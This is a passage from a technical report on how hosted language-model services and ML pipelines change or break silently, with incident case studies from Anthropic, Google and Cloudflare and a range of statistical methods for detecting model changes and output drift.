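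The compiler fault followed on 26 August and also affected TPUs. To choose each token quickly, Anthropic's software used an approximate method of finding the most probable ones. It should have made mistakes only among very improbable tokens. But the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had a bug that sometimes made the method discard the most probable token.

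This fault developed much like a correction cascade. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared, so they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that they believed was the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which then began to affect users. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations the chip had run just before.

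The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed the first fix, and the corruption fault lasted 8. Anthropic reversed the change behind the compiler fault after 9 days for Claude Haiku 3.5 and after 17 for Claude Opus 3. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the compiler fault as resolved on 9 September, and three days later Anthropic added that the fault also affected Opus 3.

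Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until complaints became more frequent late in the month. The reports also contradicted each other because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's routing change.

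Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the models by hand, and Anthropic released new software to a small group of users first. The evaluations did not show the problem users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

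A rare fault is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose that Claude normally passes 80% of the questions in a test, but only 40% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect that drop. Reducing the standard error to 0.16 points, half the size of the drop, would take 62,500 questions. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and 1,000 questions would be enough, provided the test ran at that hour and through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

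Individual customers could be affected much more than the average, because once the software had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up requests there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds had far less trouble. On Amazon's service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the two TPU faults did not occur. Requesting a specific model version did not protect customers, because the version stayed the same throughout.

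Unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known right answers, may be a better remedy than more evaluations for a fault like the compiler bug. In a comment that InfoQ reprinted in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic seemed to have none. His objection is reasonable because finding the most probable tokens in a list, unlike writing a good reply, is an ordinary sorting task with a right answer. A test could have compared the approximate method with an exact one, although it would have caught the bug only if it tried the particular settings in which the bug appeared. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

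### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. This time the cause was in the layer around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to Claude Code, which also affected the company's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and its Cowork product:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Days | Models affected | Result |
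|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent to users |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

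Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort because, at high effort, Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but misjudged how much the worse results would matter to users.

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it at every turn from then on. The model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits.

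Human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short automated test would never produce. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

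Another clue, unrelated to quality, was that some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. The deletions kept changing the text that Claude Code sent, so the system could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this led to the reports.

To correct Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length, Anthropic added a prompt instruction before its release telling the models to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. After complaints, the team removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name that evaluation or give its margin of error. With many evaluations, one may well show a drop by chance, though a drop for both models makes this less likely.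 The instruction also applied to older models that did not need the correction, and Anthropic has since told its developers to limit model-specific changes to the intended model.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's use. As in 2025, the changes overlapped and affected different groups of users, so the reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The API, which customers' programs use to call the models directly, was unaffected. A company that built its agent on the Agent SDK but ran its checks through the API would therefore have missed the problems.

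One check improved with a newer model. Anthropic reran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty code for deleting old reasoning, along with the related code it needed for context. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This result covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew about.

### Outages in Google's pipelines

None of these six faults at Anthropic came from a badly trained model. Google's experience is similar. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. It classifies each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and by whether it arose because the system was distributed, meaning spread over many computers that have to work together. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning.

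*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) classes 30% of failures as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. McGlohon reports that the usual causes are improperly validated new releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. Engineers can change the programs, settings or data at every stage, from preparing the inputs to training the model and serving its predictions. An operator who watches only for new model versions would miss most of these changes.

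These figures probably understate silent breakage. Such a review includes only outages that someone noticed and wrote up, and a crashed server is much easier to notice than a slightly worse prediction. McGlohon describes how a silent failure can unfold, with bad models going into service, predictions getting worse, and users eventually losing trust. With luck, a developer sees the decline on a dashboard before many users notice it.

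People outside the team that runs the model are often the first to notice a failure. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes an outage at a fictional online knitting shop, based on a real one. Customers complain about "weird" search results for several days, and then the finance department reports that revenue is down. The engineers find stable model settings, fresh training data and no reported server errors. They then compare 100,000 recent searches with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and discover that the searches have changed. The weather has turned warm, so customers want lighter yarn, which the shop's best supplier has run out of. The model works as before, but it can't recommend products the shop doesn't have.

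Underwood says model quality is hard to monitor, so the public detects many incidents first. But public reports can be misleading. In his story, people complained about the model's output, so an engineer might easily have spent days investigating the model or rolled back a harmless update.

### Faults that cross several components

Few public records describe the kind of failure that Wu and colleagues produced with cars and pedestrians, in which an update to one learned model makes another worse. None of the incidents at Anthropic is a clear example. In each, the quality of one model's answers fell because of the software around it, and the postmortems do not trace the damage into customers' pipelines. McGlohon notes that Google's pipelines sometimes depend on one another and share data, but sorting outages by whether they were specific to machine learning does not show how many passed from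 one model to the next.

Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, gives the best first-hand account of a fault that spread across several components. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score every request on whether a person or a program (a bot) sent it. Website owners write rules that use the score, for instance to block bots. The chain has one learned model, with a database upstream and customers' rules downstream.

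On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query that listed a model's features, the traits of a request that the model uses, then returned many of them twice. The duplicates more than doubled the length of the model's configuration file and put it over a limit of 200 features. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one at the time, and the two versions failed in different ways.

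The new software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old software raised no error and gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

The crashes began at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The team did not find and replace the bad file until 14:30, partly because they suspected an attack. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had the new permissions. Good and bad files therefore alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare does not separately report when anyone noticed the false scores. If all its customers had still been on the old software, no surge of error pages would have alerted the team.

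Cloudflare had been checking files from its users more strictly than files from its own systems, and it promised to treat both alike. It later described a further safeguard, in which its software keeps using the old file if a new one is unreadable. This would have prevented the crashes, but it would not stop a readable file with the wrong contents.

The same outage also made Cloudflare's spam detection less accurate, because it temporarily lost a source of data on the reputation of IP addresses. Email continued to flow normally, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. This case is closer to a fault that spreads to a second classifier, but the classifier lost an input entirely, and nobody had updated the model that produced that input.

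Developers have also reported that their applications broke after a model changed. In the Scientific American article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, one of them, Misra, said he had come to trust a certain behaviour in GPT, which then changed without his knowing. He said the application built on it "starts misbehaving". Such accounts make the problem plausible, but they rarely include the dates and measurements needed to show which component failed.

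In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 AI incidents documented in public sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and postmortems. Of these, 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. The dataset also contains 14 synthetic incidents, which this figure excludes. The classification includes a category for model providers' unannounced updates.

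The 53% is still a poor guide to how often an update breaks a pipeline unnoticed. Bajaj's main examples include a lawyer who submitted court citations invented by ChatGPT, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Neither involved an upstream model update. One of the six categories of failure counts as silent by definition, which raises the total. A silent failure can enter a collection of public incidents only after someone has found it, usually because it did serious harm. A support pipeline that misroutes a few hundred tickets a day probably wouldn't appear.

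## Checking whether a hosted model has changed

If the support company uses a provider's language model over an API to draft its replies, it can't inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the software that runs the model. It could wait for customers to complain, or regularly send the model the same test requests and check whether the answers have changed.

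Checking for identical answers doesn't work, because a language model can answer the same request differently even when nobody has updated it.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

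Customers can often set the temperature, T. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and at T = 0 the software picks that token.

Answers can vary even at T = 0, because the scores fluctuate. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect that order. Successive requests may also go to different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) show two weeks of GPT-4.1's responses to the single letter "x". The log probabilities (logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) were never constant but stayed close to their averages.

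An operator therefore has to compare distributions of outputs. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x when the operator first tested it, and Q(y|x) the probability now. The null hypothesis is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every test prompt x and every answer y. The operator knows neither distribution but can compare samples from both if it saved answers from the first test. If the samples differ more than chance would explain, the operator rejects the hypothesis and concludes that something has changed. Failing to reject it does not prove that the model is the same, since the samples may be too small or the prompts badly chosen.

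### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to each of about 25 prompts from the old distribution, and the same number from the new one.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text).
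3. Average this similarity over pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and mixed pairs. The test statistic is old–old plus new–new minus twice old–new.
4. Pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers match at 14, and an old answer matches a new one at 9. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the model had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to 0. The statistic estimates a maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

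Counting matching positions is a compromise between checking for identical answers and comparing accuracy. Checking only for identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but long answers are almost never identical, so it would need a huge number of samples. Comparing only the share of correct answers would miss changes that leave accuracy the same.

With 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%. The changes in this experiment were watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could detect fine-tuning on code even though the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning for one purpose can evidently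 alter a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. They examined 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves as the reference. Eleven endpoints gave distributions that differed from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

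*DiFR* (2025) describes a test for operators who can run a reference copy of the model. The test checks how highly the reference copy ranks the tokens that the API chose. Nobody outside the provider can do this with a closed model, so its customers have to compare the API's current answers with its past ones.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These contain much more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, an operator who sees only the text needs hundreds of samples to notice, while one who has the log probability can see the change almost directly.

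The method of Chauvin and colleagues, log-probability tracking, sends a very short prompt such as "x" and asks for one token of output. It repeats this N times in each period and averages each token's log probability. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. In those cases the method fills in the lowest log probability in the response, since the missing token's value cannot be higher. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two periods' means:

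S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen in either period. If three tokens' averages move from −0.50 to −0.62, from −1.20 to −1.05 and from −3.00 to −3.30, S is (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.30)/3 = 0.19. Whether 0.19 is a large change depends on how much the values normally fluctuate, which the method estimates by pooling the 2N responses and splitting them at random, as in the text test.

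To measure how small a change such methods can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 variants of a model. Some variants are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In others, some weights are removed or random noise is added to the weights. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

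The researchers compared their method with the text test and with a small accuracy test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a common benchmark. The AUC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour for a year at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used.

| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
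|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The cost difference is certain, but the accuracy difference between the first two methods is less so because their intervals overlap. Log-probability tracking has a clearer advantage in detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions were reliable only from about 6% and the text test only from 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

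The text test's low score is consistent with its earlier results, because many TinyChange variants are much closer to the original model than a quantized or substituted model would be. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method. TinyChange also has no variants with new system prompts or serving software, although such changes caused several of the recorded failures.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

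Many APIs do not return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), relies on what they call border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

The formula for P(i) explains why such prompts are so sensitive. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by δ, the first has probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ/T)). In an exact tie, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature above 0. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01, its probability at T = 1 rises to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At T = 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. With an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly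 ahead, a low temperature hides a small update, because the model gives the same token before and after it. The researchers prove a general version of this result. As T approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to infinity for almost every direction of change in the weights if the top tokens tie, and to zero if they don't.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding creates some, and the fluctuations in the scores make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at T = 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each of these border inputs 50 times to record how often each answer normally occurs.

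To check for a change, B3IT sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the record. For each prompt, it measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer, and then averages the distances over the prompts. With an even split between two answers, the distance averages 0.25 for an unchanged model and is 0.5 for one that now always gives the same answer. Raising an alarm whenever one of the usual answers failed to appear would be simpler, but with five such prompts it would give a false alarm in about three checks out of four, because each prompt has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row.

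On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking costs about the same per request as B3IT. Its yearly cost is only $0.14 because it sends one request an hour instead of 15, so it needs ten hours to collect a sample of ten.

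The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. They found at least one border input at 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts, and at up to 78% with a longer search that included models that reason before answering. They left out endpoints priced above $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded many of the strongest models. The search also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible word there is not the first token the model wrote. Border inputs for one model seldom work for another, so an operator has to search again after switching models.

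### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Both teams also looked for real changes. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year. They instead compared each run of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. At S = 1.0, the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

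They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They did not observe every endpoint for the whole period, so they had 42.8 endpoint-years of observation in total, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Another probably came from a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, though customers might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. Part of the reason is that most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served closed models, closed models had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years and open-weight models had 34 in 31.5. The rate for open-weight models would still be about four times as high, but three changes are too few for a reliable comparison. The 19 OpenAI endpoints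 showed no changes.

No provider confirmed a change. In June and July 2025, the researchers wrote to some providers about the changes suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 suspected changes were new models, new software or false alarms.

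The B3IT study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, Together AI had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers could have learned this from the changelog, but requests using the old name continued to work.

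### When the test and the pipeline see different models

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded, or 23%. Providers can also restrict access later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

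All these tests depend on the test prompts reaching the same model as the pipeline's ordinary requests, but providers may choose a model based on a request's content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request to models such as Claude Opus 5.5, for instance if it seems to involve malware. Customers can have the API retry declined requests on another Claude model. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send the rest of that conversation straight to the second model. The prompt "x" would not trigger a classifier, so a test could find no change while another model answered all the tickets about computer viruses.

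On Anthropic's API, customers have to opt in to this switching, and each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a pipeline can record the name and count the switches. In Anthropic's own applications, switching is automatic, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that automatic switching complicated independent evaluations of Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered some of the prompts, and the program recorded this in a separate log event instead of in the answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also warns customers with approved access to OpenAI's security models that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access they have.

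A dishonest seller could exploit the same weakness. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines relays, which resell access to other companies' models. A relay could recognise test prompts, send them to the advertised model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Prompts that resemble the pipeline's real traffic are harder to recognise, but they cost more than a single-letter prompt.

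Random routing is also hard to detect when it affects few requests. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault initially misrouted 0.8% of requests. If each request had that chance independently, 92% of ten-request samples would have contained no misrouted request.

### Changes that do no harm

An alarm means that the outputs have changed, but they may not be worse. In their 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues took pairs of endpoints and compared the distance between them with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The distance explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that no customer would notice.

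An alarm does not always mean that the model has changed. Miao and colleagues test an endpoint by asking it to pick from five short lists of options, such as numbers or colours, 50 times per list. They then compare how often it picks each option with a stored record. The test takes 250 requests, costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and clearly separated 16 current models from one another. But it also raised alarms when only a model's settings had changed. After the researchers added an instruction to answer in lower case or in JSON (a structured data format), the test flagged DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, it flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 31% of the time.

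Whether such a change matters depends on the pipeline. A switch to lower case, for example, matters only if a downstream rule is case-sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation. By the time the check detects a change, the old version is usually gone, so the operator can't run both versions on the same requests. The operator can compare the new model's answers only with saved ones, and so needs to run a reference set of realistic requests and store the answers before anything changes.

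### What a version-pinned name promises

Providers offer version-pinned names so that customers can avoid unannounced model changes. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises only that it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, these IDs have had no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version even though it looks like an alias. The guarantee did not cover the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5, because that name was an alias.

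The guarantee also does not cover the software around the model. Soto Valero (2026) observes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that a customer can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that updates to them occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause. The routing and compiler faults of 2025 were in this surrounding software, and their effects were not always minor.

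Google makes a weaker commitment for its Gemini models. It recommends that most production applications use a specific stable model, and says these models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases move to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. Hosting companies that serve other developers' models set their own rules. Together AI, for example, redirected a Mistral model name that included a version number.

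Pinned names also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613, the March and June versions tested in the 2023 study of GPT-4's drift. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. For everyone else, pinning postpones the change, so they have time to test the replacement while the old version still runs.

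## Monitoring what passes between models

While both versions of a model are available, an operator can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on stored records for the comparison. A pipeline needs these records for every interface, not just those with hosted models.

### What to record

A useful record of a request includes an identifier, the time, the upstream model's input and output, and the version of everything that could have affected the output, such as the model, the prompt and the serving settings. For the ticket classifier, it should include the score as well as the decision, so that the company can later work out what a different threshold would have done.

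Shankar and Parameswaran recommend logging every component's inputs and outputs, along with their provenance. An identifier on each logged prediction lets someone match it to the correct answer, which may arrive weeks later in another system.

Operators also need records of how each version handles a reference set. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running each test item several times, storing the results with the prompt and model versions, and comparing those results with limits for each risk category. An average over all tickets could hide a failure in a small but important category, such as reports of fraud.

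### Paired runs and live traffic

In a paired run, both versions receive the same inputs, so a change in what customers write cannot explain a difference in the outputs. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as "flag" or "don't flag".

Suppose the company runs both versions of its classifier on one day's 10,000 tickets. The old version flags 1,800 and the new one 2,600. Staff then label the tickets on which the two versions disagree:

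| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the new version | 90 | 1,010 | 1,100 |
| Flagged only by the old version | 40 | 260 | 300 |

D is 14%, although the flagged share rose by only 8 percentage points, because some of the changes cancel out. To compare the versions' accuracy, the company needs to label only the 1,400 tickets on which they disagree, or a sample of them, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the other 8,600. The new version corrects 350 of the old version's decisions (90 + 260) but gets 1,050 wrong that the old one got right (1,010 + 40). Accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 83%, even though the new version catches 50 more urgent tickets.

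An update may change outcomes for the better, so a high D is not in itself a failure. *RADE* points out that D also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions draft a reply to a ticket, they count as agreeing even if one reply is wrong.

A language model's output varies randomly, so the operator should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 5% of requests, and the old and new versions differ on 14%, only the extra 9 percentage points are evidence of a change. A paired run on stored requests also misses effects that appear only in use. In a real conversation, for example, the customer's second message depends on the model's first reply.

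A difference between this week's live outputs and last week's can come from changes in the model, changes in the world, or both. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, note that if a model is fixed and deterministic, and the system around it works properly, lasting changes in its performance must come from the data. After an update, the model is no longer fixed. The company can separate the two causes by running the old version on the new tickets. If the old version still flags 18%, the whole rise to 26% comes from the model. If it flags 21%, three of the eight points come from the tickets and five from the model.

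### Statistics for comparing outputs

Banks have long had to monitor models without labels, because they may wait twelve months to learn whether a borrower defaults. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the measures that banks use in the meantime. The most common is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores or categories into k bins and compares the share in each bin before and after:

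PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the old share in bin j and Pⱼ is the new one. The index is 0 if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. If a bin is empty in only one of the two periods, the index is infinite, so a label that first appears after an update needs separate handling.

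The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F(z) be the share of scores at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares at any z:

KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, if 30% of the old scores and 55% of the new ones are at or below 0.4, and the gap is smaller at every other score, the statistic is 0.25. With 10,000 scores in each period, even a gap of about 0.02 is significant at the 5% level. The test works for scores and lengths, but not for categories without a natural order, such as "billing", "technical" and "other".

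Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare outputs made up of many numbers, such as a full set of class scores or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). It uses a function k that measures the similarity of two outputs:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The text test from the previous section takes this form, with k counting matching tokens. The same random splits give a p-value here. For numerical data, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The paper sets σ to the median distance between examples.

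An operator can also train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, and test it on outputs it has not seen. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. On 1,000 unseen outputs, half from each period, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a change. Staff can then start by examining the outputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new period. However, the classifier must not see a timestamp or a running ticket number. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) warns that such features separate any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

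### Why an alarm does not measure harm

Suppose the company knows only that the flagged share rose from 18% to 26%. With two bins, flagged and not flagged, the stability index is:

PSI = (0.26 − 0.18) × ln(0.26/0.18) + (0.74 − 0.82) × ln(0.74/0.82) = 0.029 + 0.008 ≈ 0.038

This is well below the usual alarm level of 0.1. The index would reach that level only if the classifier flagged about 31.5% of tickets, 75% more than before the update.

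A two-proportion test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The average of the two shares is 22%, and each day has 10,000 tickets:

z = 0.08/√(0.22 × 0.78 × 2/10,000) ≈ 14

Chance rarely produces values above 2, so the change is certainly real. If the company received only 100 tickets a day, the same shares would give a z of 1.4, which chance could easily explain, and the stability index would still be 0.038. With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few practitioners would worry about such a change.

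One proposed measure does not depend on sample size. It divides the change in each bin by √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)) and averages the results, weighted by qⱼ. For the tickets this gives 0.21, above its suggested limit of 0.1, so whether the company gets an alarm depends on which measure it uses.

Neither the stability index nor z measures harm. Staff receive 800 more tickets a day, which is about 67 hours of work at five minutes each. Whether that is too much depends on how many of the extra tickets are urgent and how serious it is to miss one. In the paired run, 50 of the extra 800 were urgent.

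Harm can also occur when both numbers are zero. Suppose another update leaves the flagged share at 18%, but the 1,800 flagged tickets now include 600 urgent and 1,200 routine ones, instead of 900 of each. The pipeline misses 300 more urgent tickets a day, and no statistic based on the flagged share can detect it. A paired run would, because at least 600 tickets would switch between flagged and unflagged. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes a similar point about safety classifiers. Harmful content that a classifier misses is counted as passed traffic, so it does not raise the share of content blocked.

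### Text and structured outputs

An operator can track simple properties of a language model's output even when the output has no score. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that tools for monitoring language models have converged on the KS test for continuous measurements and the stability index for categories.

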